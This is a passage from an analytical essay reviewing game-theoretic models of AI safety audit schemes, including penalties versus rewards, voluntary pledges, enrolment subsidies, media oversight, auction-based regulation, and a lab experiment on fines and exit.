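When everyone has to take part, a penalty budget of 0.25 per head makes full contribution stable, because a lone free-rider in a group of five saves 1 but pays the whole 1.25. Universal free-riding is also stable, because the five then split the penalty and each pays only 0.25, less than the 1 they save. Everyone ends up contributing only if more than about 89% of players contribute at the start. A budget of 0.5 lowers that threshold to 52%, and only a budget above 1 guarantees contribution from any starting point.

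The right to leave makes universal free-riding unstable. With a budget of 0.25, free-riders in a group with only other free-riders lose 0.75 each, so they do better by leaving and earning 0. Once most players are out, two contributors who happen to meet earn 1.5 each, and others copy them. Without penalties, free-riders would then return and the cycle would start again, but a budget above 0.2 prevents them from spreading among contributors, so the cycle eventually ends in cooperation. The penalty only has to protect cooperation once it exists, because the option to leave is enough to end universal free-riding.

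In the example, this cuts the necessary budget to a fifth. If participants' fees fund the budget, contributors keep about 1.3 each when the budget is just above 0.2, but only 0.5 when it is 1. Sasaki and colleagues get similar results when they cap individual penalties or when the institution punishes only one free-rider as an example.

The saving depends on the institution's limited capacity to punish. If each free-rider faced the same penalty regardless of how many others there were, contributing would either always be worthwhile or never be, and there would be no trap to escape. The model better fits an audit regulator that can pursue only one or two developers at a time.

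The model also puts no limit on how long the escape takes. A population can swing sharply between contributing, free-riding and staying out before it settles. In the example, only a budget above about 0.67 prevents the population from returning to a state in which everyone stays out.

### Why rewards gain less

The thresholds for rewards are also 0.2 and 1, but the outcomes between them differ. Compulsory participation leads to a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders. A lone contributor collects the whole reward budget, so contributors do better than free-riders when they are rare. When everyone contributes, each gets only a fifth of the budget, and a player does better by free-riding.

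Leaving is attractive only if the payoff from staying in the mixture of contributors and free-riders is below 0. A free-rider earns 3 times the share of contributors, minus the fee of 0.5, so it breaks even when a sixth of participants contribute. A budget of about 0.28 per head produces that share. Players leave if the budget is smaller and stay in the same mixture as before if it is larger.

| Incentive per head | Penalties, compulsory | Penalties, optional | Rewards, compulsory | Rewards, optional |
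|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | All free-ride | Nearly all stay out | All free-ride | Nearly all stay out |
| 0.2 to 0.28 | Depends on the start | All contribute | Up to 17% contribute | Nearly all stay out |
| 0.28 to 1 | Depends on the start | All contribute | More than 17% contribute | Same as compulsory |
| Above 1 | All contribute | All contribute | All contribute | All contribute |

An institution can also escape the trap without letting anyone leave. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) show in *First carrot, then stick* that an institution with a fixed budget should reward contributors while they are rare and switch to penalties once about half the players contribute. In the example, this policy lowers the budget that guarantees full contribution from 1 to about 0.52 per head, still well above the 0.2 needed with penalties and a right to leave.

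Rewards can also attract players who sign up and then leave. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025), players decide whether to accept an agreement to cooperate, then cooperate, cheat or leave. The option to leave makes them slightly more willing to sign, but most who sign then leave. If the institution rewards everyone who signs and doesn't cheat, some players sign, leave and collect the reward. Rewarding only those who cooperate prevents this, although the looser rule can produce higher total payoffs when leaving has a high payoff. A subsidy for joining an audit scheme would have the same weakness if developers could withdraw before the audit and keep the money.

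People may not behave as these models predict. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013), rewards had a stronger effect than penalties when participation was voluntary.

### Staying out of an audit is not harmless

An outsider in Sasaki's game earns 0 whatever the others do, and its absence harms nobody, but a developer that avoids audits can usually still release its system. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, contrast this with vaccines, which earn their makers a profit only after the authorities approve them.

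Suppose five developers face the payoffs in Sasaki's example, with a penalty budget of 0.25 per developer. We change the payoffs slightly by assuming that a developer outside the scheme can launch sooner and so takes some business from each audited rival. We measure this lost business in units of the cost of complying.

| Business taken from each audited rival | Earnings of a lone outsider (it would earn 1.5 inside) | Earnings of two compliant developers that join while three stay out (0 if nobody joins) | Result |
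|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | All join and comply |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | All join and comply |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | Some leave |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | −0.3 | Nobody joins |

The scheme no longer keeps every firm in once an outsider can take more than 0.375 from each rival. Larger penalties don't prevent this, because they apply only to members. When firms leave, the penalties for the remaining members also shrink. A member that is alone in cutting corners pays 1.25 in a scheme with five members but 0.75 in one with three, which is less than the cost of complying.

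Developers outside the scheme may benefit from it even without taking business from anyone. If careful developers make the public trust AI in general, some of that trust will benefit outsiders too. A member of a fully compliant scheme gets a benefit of 3 and gives up 1.5 for it, a net gain of 1.5, so an outsider that gets more than half the benefit for free is better off staying out.

Two published models support the objection. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto, 2024) analyzes a five-player game with a multiplier of 3 and no penalties, in which players who opt out can help or harm those who take part. Cooperation can't survive when the players who opt out earn a positive income and do harm. For example, everyone ends up opting out if each player who does so earns 0.5 and removes 0.8 from the pool.

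*Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds contributors who give up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders. If outsiders earn 1 and do no harm, the population consists of punishers 86% of the time. If each outsider removes 1 from the pool, that share falls to 13%, and everyone stays out 85% of the time. But punishers still prevail under the same harm when outsiders earn only 0.5. The punishers in this model are other players, so the figures don't carry over directly to a regulator, but they suggest that a scheme can survive harmful outsiders if those outsiders earn little enough.

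Outsiders who contribute to the pool can also encourage free-riding. In Song and colleagues' model, when outsiders earn 0.5 and each adds 1 to the pool, the population free-rides all the time. Free-riders gain enough from the outsiders' contributions that they no longer have a reason to leave.

Harm to the public doesn't change developers' behaviour in these models either, but it would make the transition to cooperation more dangerous. In Sasaki's model, an industry of free-riders becomes cooperative after a period in which most players opt out. In frontier AI, most developers could spend that period releasing systems that no outsider has checked.

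### Which audit schemes resemble the game

Sasaki stresses that the institution must be able to turn away anyone who won't pay the fee. He and his colleagues give examples such as commercial contracts and medieval guilds. An audit scheme can do this if developers need a certificate to sell their systems. Hadfield and Clark's plan, which would require developers to buy regulatory services from licensed regulators, would work this way. A developer that opted out could not take business from audited rivals because it could not sell its system.

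However, such a strict rule also makes leaving unattractive. In the race described earlier, with a 60% risk of disaster, two developers that both cut corners each earn 30 without detection and about 25 when the detection rate is 60%. Leaving the market would earn them nothing, so they would stay and keep cutting corners unless the fee or the penalties took away nearly everything they earned. The scheme would then have the same effect as the compulsory version of the game, and its penalties would have to be large enough to deter cutting corners on their own.

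The game fits better if developers have a modest, safe alternative to joining the audit scheme. A government could require certificates only for systems above a certain level of capability, or for sales to hospitals and public agencies. A developer that didn't want an audit could still sell simpler products elsewhere. For small penalties to work, developers would have to earn more from that business than from joining a scheme full of corner-cutters, but less than from joining one full of careful developers. The business would also have to be harmless, which a government could check more easily for simple products than for frontier models.

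Voluntary labels and pledges are the least like the game, because a developer can refuse them and still release the same system to the same customers. In the race, an unaudited developer that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 60, and the rival earns nothing. The developer would earn 50 by joining and being safe. A scheme that binds its members regardless of what outsiders do would therefore lose those members.

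The 2021 paper by Han and colleagues avoids this problem by making the pledge conditional. Two developers can agree to be safe and accept a sanction if they break the agreement. If either refuses, both may race without penalty, so refusing brings no advantage over a careful rival. With the payoffs above, a developer that offers to commit earns 50 if its rival also commits and 30 if its rival refuses, while one that refuses earns 30 either way. In the simulations, such pledges make unsafe development less common in the dilemma zone. When the risk is only 10%, both developers do better by racing, so they refuse the pledge and keep the gains that blanket sanctions would take away.

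Someone still has to detect broken pledges, which do appear in the simulations when sanctions are weak. An auditor could do this. But if one developer refuses to pledge, the arrangement allows the other to become unsafe too so that it isn't undercut. The public then faces two unsafe developers instead of one. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more than two developers. However, if six developers each pledged on the condition that everyone joined, one refusal would release the other five.

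## Dividing a budget between joining and complying

An audit scheme with a limited budget can pay developers to join or spend the money on making its members comply. Han studies how to divide the budget in the paper on committed cooperation mentioned at the start, whose subtitle is *Ensuring Participation is as Important as Enhancing Compliance*.

Two players meet once. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so both earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other earns 2. Before they play, each decides whether to sign an agreement to cooperate. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and they then share a fee.

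A strategy consists of three choices: whether to sign, what to do under an agreement, and what to do without one. This gives eight strategies:

- Two honest strategies sign and cooperate under the agreement. One of them also cooperates when the other player refuses to sign. The other, which we can call the conditional signer, defects in that case.
- Two cheating strategies sign and then defect. They also differ only in what they do without an agreement.
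- Four strategies refuse to sign. Their plans for what to do under an agreement never matter, so in practice there are only two kinds of refuser, those who cooperate and those who defect.

An institution has a budget of u per player. It gives αu to each player who signs the agreement, even if the other player refuses. It uses the remaining (1 − α)u either to reward each signer who cooperates under the agreement or to penalize each one who cheats.

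### Two conditions

Suppose the institution uses rewards and a player has signed with an honest partner. The player's payoffs are:

honest: 1 − (fee / 2) + αu + (1 − α)u

cheating: 2 − (fee / 2) + αu

The fee and the signing payment appear in both lines, so honesty pays better when

(1 − α)u > 1

Penalties lead to the same condition, because they subtract (1 − α)u from the cheat's payoff instead of adding it to the honest player's.

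The other condition, which concerns signing, is that α is positive. A conditional signer among refusers who defect never gets an agreement, so it defects too and pays no fee. It earns αu and the refusers earn 0. If α is zero, they earn the same, and signing can spread only by chance until signers begin to meet each other.

With a budget of 1.5, the first condition becomes (1 − α) × 1.5 > 1, so α must be below one third. The second condition requires only that α be above zero.

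### Where the best split lies

These limits leave a wide range. The next table applies Han's equations to a budget of 1.5, with a shared fee of 1, a hundred players and the paper's learning rate of 0.1. It shows the approximate share of time that players cooperate in the long run.

| Share spent on signing | Rest spent on penalties | Rest spent on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 82% |
| 10% | 70% | 82% |
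| 20% | 71% | 77% |
| 30% | 66% | 61% |
| 40% | 53% | 36% |

With penalties alone, the population consists of refusers who defect about 41% of the time. Penalties don't apply to them because they never signed anything. When a fifth of the budget goes to signing, the chance that one conditional signer takes over a population of refusers rises from 1.8% to 4%.

Only signers can earn rewards, so rewards already give players a reason to sign, and a separate signing payment adds little here. When 40% of the budget goes to signing, only 0.9 is left for compliance. This is less than the 1 that a player gains by cheating, so cheats spread under both schemes. Cooperation starts to fall before the signing share reaches the limit of one third, because cheats are then at such a small disadvantage that they often survive by luck.

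Han's simulations use budgets of 1 and 2 and show the same pattern. Paying people to sign improves cooperation more under penalties than under rewards, and the best share of the budget to spend on signing rises with the fee. When both the budget and the fee are small (1 and 0.5), paying nothing for signing is better. With a budget of 2, a signing payment helps at every simulated fee, even under rewards.

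The fee matters more under penalties because honest signers get no reward to offset it. In a large population, conditional signing is risk-dominant over refusing and defecting if

fee < 2 × (1 + 2αu) with penalties

fee < 2 × (1 + u + αu) with rewards

With a budget of 1.5 and no signing payment, the highest workable fee is 2 under penalties and 5 under rewards. Spending a fifth of the budget on a signing payment raises these limits to 3.2 and 5.6.

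The subtitle's claim is therefore true in the sense that a scheme can fail at either signing or compliance, but it doesn't mean that the two should get equal funding. In the example, the best share of the budget for signing is under a quarter with penalties and close to zero with rewards.

### Why mistakes help

Han also lets players sign or refuse by mistake. This slightly increases cooperation, because it gives the two honest strategies different payoffs. When everyone signs without error, there is always an agreement, so honest players who would cooperate even without one earn as much as conditional signers. These unconditional cooperators can then spread by chance, and players who refuse to sign and defect can exploit them.

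If players sometimes fail to sign by accident, unconditional cooperators lose out in those meetings and conditional signers displace them. The best share of the budget to spend on signing also falls as these mistakes become more common.

Han checked about 860,000 combinations of budget, fee, split and error rate to see which strategies could be evolutionarily stable. Conditional signing was the only cooperative strategy that was stable in any of them, and only when the error rate was above zero and the budget was at least 1, the cost of cooperating.

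### What rewards cost

Rewards do better than penalties in most of Han's simulations, except when the budget and the fee are both very low. But the comparison gives both schemes the same budget per player, and what they actually spend can differ. If everyone in the example signs and cooperates, a reward scheme pays out 1.5 per player every time. A penalty scheme that spends a fifth of its budget on signing pays out only 0.3, because it has nobody to punish. Each player's half of the fee is 0.5, which would cover the penalty scheme's costs but only a third of the reward scheme's.

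*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) analyses this difference in games without an agreement to sign. Rewards cost more when more players cooperate, and penalties cost more when more defect. If players almost always copy those who do better, and the incentive is large enough to make cooperating more profitable than defecting, the paper's formulas imply that rewards cost about 19% more than penalties in a population of a hundred. If the incentive is too small, penalties cost more.

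These totals count spending only until the population becomes all cooperators or all defectors. They leave out the cost of rewarding a fully cooperative population every year, which would be the main expense of a successful audit scheme.

### When the agreement is about coordination

The best split also depends on how much a player can gain by breaking the agreement. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) applies the same split to two firms choosing between technologies. The firms do better if they choose different technologies, so they can agree that whichever takes the more profitable one will compensate the other. The budget and the fee are both 1.

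In the version where the better technology earns 5 and the other earns 1, coordination stays low however the institution divides the budget. With rewards, it falls towards zero as more money goes to signing. In the version where the technologies earn 2 and 1, rewards work almost equally well for any share spent on signing up to about 90%, while penalties work best when that share is about 60%.

The size of the compensation probably explains the difference. In the first version, the firm with the better technology owes 2, so a budget of 1 can't make it pay even if all the money goes to compliance. In the second version, it owes only 0.5. Cheating also becomes less profitable there when both firms do it, because two firms that both take the better technology earn only 0.5 each before the fee.

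Ogbo and colleagues conclude that rewards consistently work better than penalties, but in their comparison penalties did slightly better in much of the first version. An audit scheme should therefore estimate what a developer would gain by breaking its promise before setting aside money for enrolment. If the compliance budget can't cover that gain, paying more developers to enrol only adds members who will cheat.

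### Signing and then leaving

Players in Han's model must play the game whether or not they sign. Song and Han let players leave after signing. If either player leaves, both receive a fixed exit payoff between 0 and 1, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. With three possible actions instead of two, there are eighteen strategies.

Without rewards, cooperation nearly disappears as soon as signing has a cost. Song and Han compare a strict reward rule, which pays only signers who cooperate, with a flexible one, which pays every signer who doesn't cheat. When both players have signed, the payoffs before the fee are:

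| What the player does after signing | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 1 + reward | 1 + reward |
| Cooperates with a cheat | −1 + reward | −1 + reward |
| Leaves | Exit payoff | Exit payoff + reward |

A higher exit payoff therefore draws players away from cooperation under the flexible rule but mainly hurts cheats under the strict rule. With an exit payoff of 0.1, cooperation takes over under the strict rule once the reward exceeds about 0.75. This threshold is lower than the gain of 1 from cheating, probably because players who leave deprive cheats of victims.

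More cooperation doesn't always make players better off. When the fee is high, most players may cooperate and still have negative payoffs if we exclude the reward, which is a transfer from the institution. The flexible rule produces higher total payoffs mainly when the reward is at most about 0.5.

The study suggests when to pay a joining subsidy, but not how to divide a budget between joining and complying. Paying the subsidy when the audit is complete, whatever the auditor finds, would stop developers from taking the money and then withdrawing, and would keep the subsidy separate from any reward for passing.

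### Voluntary safety pledges

The conditional safety pledges of Han and colleagues, described in the previous section, apply the idea of signing first to the race between two developers. Their model has five strategies:

- sign, keep the pledge and punish a rival that breaks it
- sign and keep the pledge, but never punish
- sign and cheat
- refuse and openly cut corners
- refuse but develop safely anyway

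Punishment slows the cheater down, but it also slows the punisher. In a second version, an outside institution does the punishing, so there are only four strategies.

The dilemma zone again runs from a risk of 33% to 78%. In the simulations, most developers refuse to sign and openly cut corners when the risk is below this zone. In the lower part of the zone, most sign and punish cheats. At higher risks, most develop safely without signing, because the danger to themselves is enough to stop them from cutting corners.

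Han and colleagues compare this with punishing all unsafe conduct. When punishment is effective and places little burden on the punisher, pledges help mainly by avoiding over-regulation of low-risk races. When the burden is heavy, punishing all unsafe conduct still leaves much of it in the dilemma zone. Pledges reduce it, although some cheats remain. The version with an institution gives similar results.

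A government using pledges doesn't have to know how risky the technology is, because developers sign when they expect to gain from mutual safety. This is useful early on, when the risk is hard to measure. For the same reason, developers will refuse pledges that would mainly protect other people. At a 10% risk, two racing developers earn 67.5 each and two safe developers earn 50 each, so a government that wanted everyone to sign for the public's sake would have to pay each signer more than 17.5.

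As in Han's model, a lone signer earns as much as the refusers around it. Two signers in the dilemma zone earn more than two refusers, so signing can spread without a subsidy.

Bova and colleagues suggest in their preprint that private auditors could enforce such pledges alongside government targets. Better detection would make a pledge more credible, and pledges might let the government keep its payments to auditors low. They add that pledges can't replace targets when harm falls on outsiders.

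### Paying firms to enrol

Bova and colleagues cite Han's result when discussing auditor entry and expect a similar one to hold for audits, but they don't model it. In Han's model, all players are of one kind, and any two can form an agreement. An audit needs one auditor and one developer, who have different costs and different reasons not to take part, so a subsidy has to be justified separately for each.

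If the law requires audits, developers don't need to be paid to enrol, and the whole budget can go to compliance. In a voluntary scheme, the size of the subsidy depends on whether the safety rules bind a member whose rivals stay out. At the 60% risk used earlier, with no penalties for outsiders, the race gives these figures:

| Type of scheme | Payment needed to attract the first developer | Payment needed to keep the last one from leaving |
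|---|---|---|
| Binds members only if the rival joins | Anything above 0 | None |
| Binds members whatever the rival does | More than 30 | More than 10 |

Under the conditional scheme, the first developer to join keeps racing until its rival joins, so any payment leaves it better off. Under the unconditional scheme, the first to join has to develop safely while its rival still develops unsafely, and its earnings fall from 30 to 0. Once both have joined, a developer that leaves the unconditional scheme earns 60 instead of 50. If it leaves the conditional scheme, its rival can race too, and both earn 30.

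Only the conditional scheme therefore gives a lone joiner the same starting position as those who stay out, as in Han's game. The table also leaves out the cost of the audit. In Han's game, nobody pays the fee until both players have signed, but a developer might have to pay for an audit even if its rival never joins.

### Paying auditors to enter

For auditors, the equivalent of Han's split divides the budget between an entry subsidy, which every auditor receives, and a vigilant payment, which the government withdraws after a miss. Suppose the total is 1.5 per firm audited and auditors could earn 0.5 elsewhere. If firms respond to good audits, a high-quality auditor keeps both parts and earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 however the government divides the money. A low-quality auditor keeps only the entry subsidy. Moving money from the vigilant payment to the entry subsidy helps only low-quality auditors,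 so the best share for entry is zero.

This changes when good auditors risk losing the vigilant payment. The first entrants may face firms that cut corners whatever the auditor does. If an auditor loses its payment only for the firm it missed, attracting a high-quality auditor takes a vigilant payment of 2.5, as calculated earlier. An entry subsidy of 0.5 and a vigilant payment of 1.67 would also attract one, for a total of 2.17. The high-quality auditor would then earn 0.5 + (0.6 × 1.67) − 1 = 0.5. A low-quality auditor would also earn 0.5, so giving entry a larger share would make careless work more profitable than careful work.

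An auditor also has to buy its tools before it has any clients, whereas a lone signer in Han's game spends nothing. If few developers have enrolled, a small entry payment won't be enough to bring an auditor into the market. In the earlier example of six developers, an auditor needed at least 7.5 audits a year to stay in business. If only one developer enrols and buys four audits, the government would have to pay an auditor an extra $2.1 million a year to enter. If a second developer enrols, bringing the total to eight audits, the auditor enters without the extra money. The government would therefore do better to pay the second developer to enrol, if that developer would accept less than $2.1 million a year.

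## Models that add users, the press and competition for approval

A government that pays auditors for good work needs a budget and a way to discover what they miss. Users could instead provide the incentive by refusing to adopt AI systems that no competent auditor has checked. A careless auditor would then lose its income without the government paying or withholding anything.

### Users who care who did the checking

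Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model this idea with three populations that learn by imitation. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to build it safely or cut corners, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules or avoid the cost of doing so. The regulators can be private audit firms. A peer-reviewed version, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026), reaches the same conclusions.

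The table shows what each party earns when a user adopts the system, using the paper's main values. The user is assumed to lose a tenth as much from an unsafe system as they gain from a safe one.

| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3, plus any reward for the catch |
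| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, nobody earns anything, and safe developers and enforcing regulators each lose the 0.5 they have spent.

Regulators earn a payoff of 4 from each adoption because the model assumes their funding grows with AI use, for example through a tax on sales. Without a reward for catching unsafe developers, regulators always do better by not enforcing the rules. Developers then cut corners, and users refuse the technology if unsafe systems would harm them. Larger fines on developers make no difference because no regulator imposes them.

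A government reward for catching unsafe developers has the same weakness as the bounties discussed earlier. If all users adopt, a reward above 1 makes enforcement worthwhile when all developers are unsafe, but no reward can make it worthwhile once all developers are safe.

The other remedy is for users to adopt only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce then earns 0 instead of 4, and enforcement pays when

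(share of users willing to adopt) × [revenue per adoption + (share of unsafe developers) × (reward for a catch − cost of punishing)] > cost of enforcing

If every developer is safe, this reduces to share × 4 > 0.5, so enforcement pays for itself once more than 12.5% of users are willing to adopt on these terms. Regulators therefore have a reason to keep enforcing even when developers are already safe. In the simulations, this produced adoption, safe development and enforcement together, whatever the reward for catching unsafe developers. Users' money works like a vigilant payment because careless regulators lose it.

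This discipline applies only to the regulator. An unsafe developer with a good regulator makes its sale and keeps 2.5 after the fine, so the fine still has to exceed the cost of safety.

The paper's version with visible reputations leaves out users who adopt blindly. If we add them, a careless regulator would keep the revenue from these users and lose only the revenue from discerning ones. Enforcement would still pay if discerning users made up more than 12.5% of all users.

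This stops working when enforcement is expensive. If enforcement costs 5, the revenue of 4 can't cover it even if every user is discerning. If unsafe AI harms users, they never adopt it and developers never become safe. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, discerning users can be worse off than blind ones, because they turn down systems that would benefit them. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for frontier models and suggest that governments subsidise promising evaluators, although users were supposed to make such payments unnecessary.

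Getting started is also a problem, because a regulator that enforces before any users are willing to adopt loses 0.5 each time, much like an auditor that buys tools before it has clients.

### Who informs the users

Users in this model learn for free which regulators are good. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population of commentators, such as journalists, who have to pay to find out. A commentator that investigates always gives correct advice. One that doesn't bother is wrong some of the time, which damages its reputation. Investigating pays better than guessing when

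(share of users who follow the advice) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating

Suppose that half of all guesses are wrong and the commentator loses 1 from a mistake. If investigating costs 0.5 and every user follows the advice, any gain from being right is enough to make investigating worthwhile. If only half of users follow it, the gain has to exceed 1. If investigating costs 5, the gain has to exceed 9 even when every user follows the advice.

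Commentators face the same participation problem as auditors, although the model doesn't include the option to leave. If being right earns 0.2 and the other figures stay the same, a careful commentator loses 0.3 and a guesser loses 0.4. Careful work is better than guessing, but leaving would be better than either, as with fines on negligent auditors.

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they report accurately on developers, an unsafe developer loses the whole sale, worth 4, instead of paying a fine of 1.5. Developers then become safe, and regulators stop enforcing because enforcement is no longer needed. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. If commentators report on regulators, enforcement remains necessary and the results resemble those for users who can see reputations. In both cases, commentators stop investigating and unsafe development increases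 when commentators have little reputation to gain or lose.

Journalists can 
check whether an auditor has suitable tools and publishes its methods more easily than they can check whether an AI system is safe. Reporting on developers looks more powerful than reporting on auditors, but it requires journalists to assess the AI system themselves, which is the expensive work that auditors are supposed to do.

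Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator and make users pay for reliable information. Users can adopt every AI system, refuse every system, follow a free media outlet whose advice is no better than a coin toss, or pay for an outlet that is usually right. In one of the paper's examples, a user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. The better outlet charges 0.05 and is right 90% of the time.

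With these figures, paying for the outlet is a user's best choice only if between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better to refuse everything, and above it they do better to adopt everything. If checking pushes the share of safe developers above the range, users no longer have a reason to pay for it, which produces the same cycle of complacency and relapse as among auditors.

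In the version with very large populations, 38.6% of starting points led to unsafe development and no adoption instead of the cycle. Smaller simulated populations could escape that state because players occasionally tried something new.

A related model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), treats trust as a decision to monitor less after good experiences. In this model, developers tend to provide safe systems when monitoring is fairly cheap and they face meaningful punishment for unsafe ones. User demand can therefore replace some of the government's payments, but somebody still has to fund the checking during long periods when nothing seems wrong.

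### Language models in the same roles

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested the three-population game on language models. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or three of Mistral Large, played a user, a developer and a regulator. Each received the payoffs in words and chose without communicating with the others. Games lasted either one round or ten, and players in the ten-round games could respond to earlier choices.

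GPT-4o and Mistral Large departed from the theory in different ways. The theory predicts that users, developers and regulators will all cooperate when users can see the regulator's reputation and enforcement is cheap. In one-round games under these conditions, GPT-4o mostly cooperated in all three roles. With Mistral Large, users usually refused to cooperate, developers cut corners and regulators did not enforce. When enforcement was expensive, GPT-4o still tended to cooperate, although the theory predicts much less cooperation.

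When users can't see reputations, the theory usually predicts that they will adopt unsafe, unregulated systems. GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt them when playing a user, and enforced more often than predicted when playing a regulator. Mistral Large tended towards full cooperation, even when enforcement was expensive.

Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's choices came closer to the theory. The developers and regulators it played cooperated at first and then less, while the users it played trusted little throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation dipped and then recovered, even in the setting where it had collapsed in one-round games. Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a strict regulator or a risk-taking user. In most of these games, both models went back to users refusing, developers building unsafely and regulators not enforcing.

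Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combine the payoffs with attitudes to AI regulation in their training data. The wording of the instructions could also affect the models' choices. Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar test with four roles and the same software, and their paper includes the prompt. The prompt calls the choices Option A and Option B without saying which action each one stands for. For three of the four roles, it describes the uncooperative action first but gives Option A the payoffs of the cooperative one. A model that matched descriptions to labels in order would have mixed up the two actions in those roles.

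Such simulations can test whether a theoretical result survives when players don't simply maximise their payoffs. They may also show how AI agents would behave if companies or regulators let them make these decisions. They are poor evidence about real firms and auditors, which have to pay salaries, consult lawyers and protect their licences. Two models also produced opposite results in the same game, and a hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to a survey of a hundred firms. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might behave differently.

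### Bidding for approval

Competition among developers is another possible source of incentives. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper revised in 2026, propose that developers compete for a reward by making their models safer than the law requires. The auction has four steps:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance and announces a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
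2. Each firm decides how much to spend on compliance and submits its model. The amount it spends is its bid.
3. The regulator tests the models, rejects those below the minimum and approves the rest for release.
4. The regulator pairs the approved models at random and gives the premium to the more compliant model in each pair.

Economists call this an all-pay auction because losers don't get their money back. The regulator doesn't need to see what a firm spent, given the model's assumption that more spending always produces more compliance.

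The paper compares the auction with a baseline that has the same minimum but no premium. In the baseline, firms spend just enough to pass, and a firm stays out if releasing its model is worth less than that. In the auction, a firm's best bid is

cost of the minimum + (chance of winning) × (average value of the premium to the firms it beats)

Suppose meeting the minimum costs $50 million and firms value the premium at between $0 and $50 million, with every amount equally likely. One firm values the premium at $30 million and the release of its model at $45 million. In the baseline it would lose $5 million, so it stays out. In the auction it has a 60% chance of winning, and the firms it beats value the premium at $15 million on average. It therefore spends $50 million + 0.6 × $15 million = $59 million. Its expected profit is $45 million + 0.6 × $30 million − $59 million = $4 million, so it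 takes part and exceeds the minimum.

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15%. These figures come from the model's equations and simulated valuations, not from the behaviour of firms. The 20% refers to spending on compliance, which need not make an AI model 20% safer. The increase also depends on how much it costs to meet the minimum. If valuations are evenly spread, the paper's formula implies that spending rises by about 19% when the minimum costs a quarter of the most any firm could gain, but only about 10% when it costs three-quarters. The gain in participation nearly disappears when the minimum is very cheap or very expensive to meet.

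The paper's only test on real systems concerns the link between cost and compliance. Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of faces and raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. A measure of unfair errors fell from 22.6 to 9.4. The result supports the assumption that fairer models cost more, because developers have to collect more data, but it doesn't show how developers would bid.

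The baseline also makes the auction look better than it should, because the regulator gives firms nothing in the baseline and a valuable premium in the auction. In a fairer comparison, the regulator would spend the same amount in both. If every approved firm received half the premium, the firm in the example would earn $45 million + $15 million − $50 million = $10 million, instead of the $4 million it earns under the auction. The flat subsidy would therefore give firms a stronger incentive to take part, but those that did would do only the minimum, whereas the auction would get them to comply more fully.

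Random pairing is also a problem when there are few developers. Six developers would form three pairs, and the second-safest would get nothing if it were paired with the safest. The paper suggests repeating the draw many times or dividing the premium according to rank.

The law forbids firms to release a model without approval, so a firm that stays out of the auction gives up its sales. The auction therefore doesn't solve the problem of getting firms to join a voluntary scheme.

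The design also assumes that the regulator can measure compliance accurately at no cost. The premium gives developers a new reason to inflate their scores, for example by training a model to do well on the regulator's tests. An auction would therefore need better auditors than a simple pass mark would, but the design includes no payment to attract them.

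## What experiments with people and real auditors show

The models described so far predict behaviour from payoffs. Two experiments test some of these predictions, one with students who could leave a game of fines and rewards, and the other with professional pollution auditors in India.

### Fines too small to change the rational choice

Bravo and Squazzoni recruited 144 students at the University of Brescia in 2012 for a game similar to Sasaki's. In each round, the computer formed new groups of six, and each player chose whether to give up 10 units so that the other five could share 20. Each player earned 10 if all six cooperated and 0 if nobody did. A player who was the only one to refuse earned 20.

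After ten introductory rounds, the students played ten more under one of six sets of rules, with 24 students in each. Some could sit out a round and earn 0. Some faced a fine of 5 for free-riding, and others received a reward of 5 for cooperating, which the computer applied without error. Free-riding saved 10, so it still earned more than cooperating under every set of rules.

| Incentive | Cooperation, no exit | Cooperation among those who stayed in, exit allowed | Choices to leave |
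|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 21% | 1% |
| Fine of 5 | 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Reward of 5 | 32% | 49% | 2% |

When nobody could leave, the fine raised cooperation from 15% to 55%, although it was only ten euro cents. The reward had less than half that effect. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that a fine marks free-riding as wrong, so players treat the choice as a moral one. They also cite earlier work in which weak sanctions reduced cooperation because people began to see the game as a contest between self-interested players. A small fine can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on how people interpret it.

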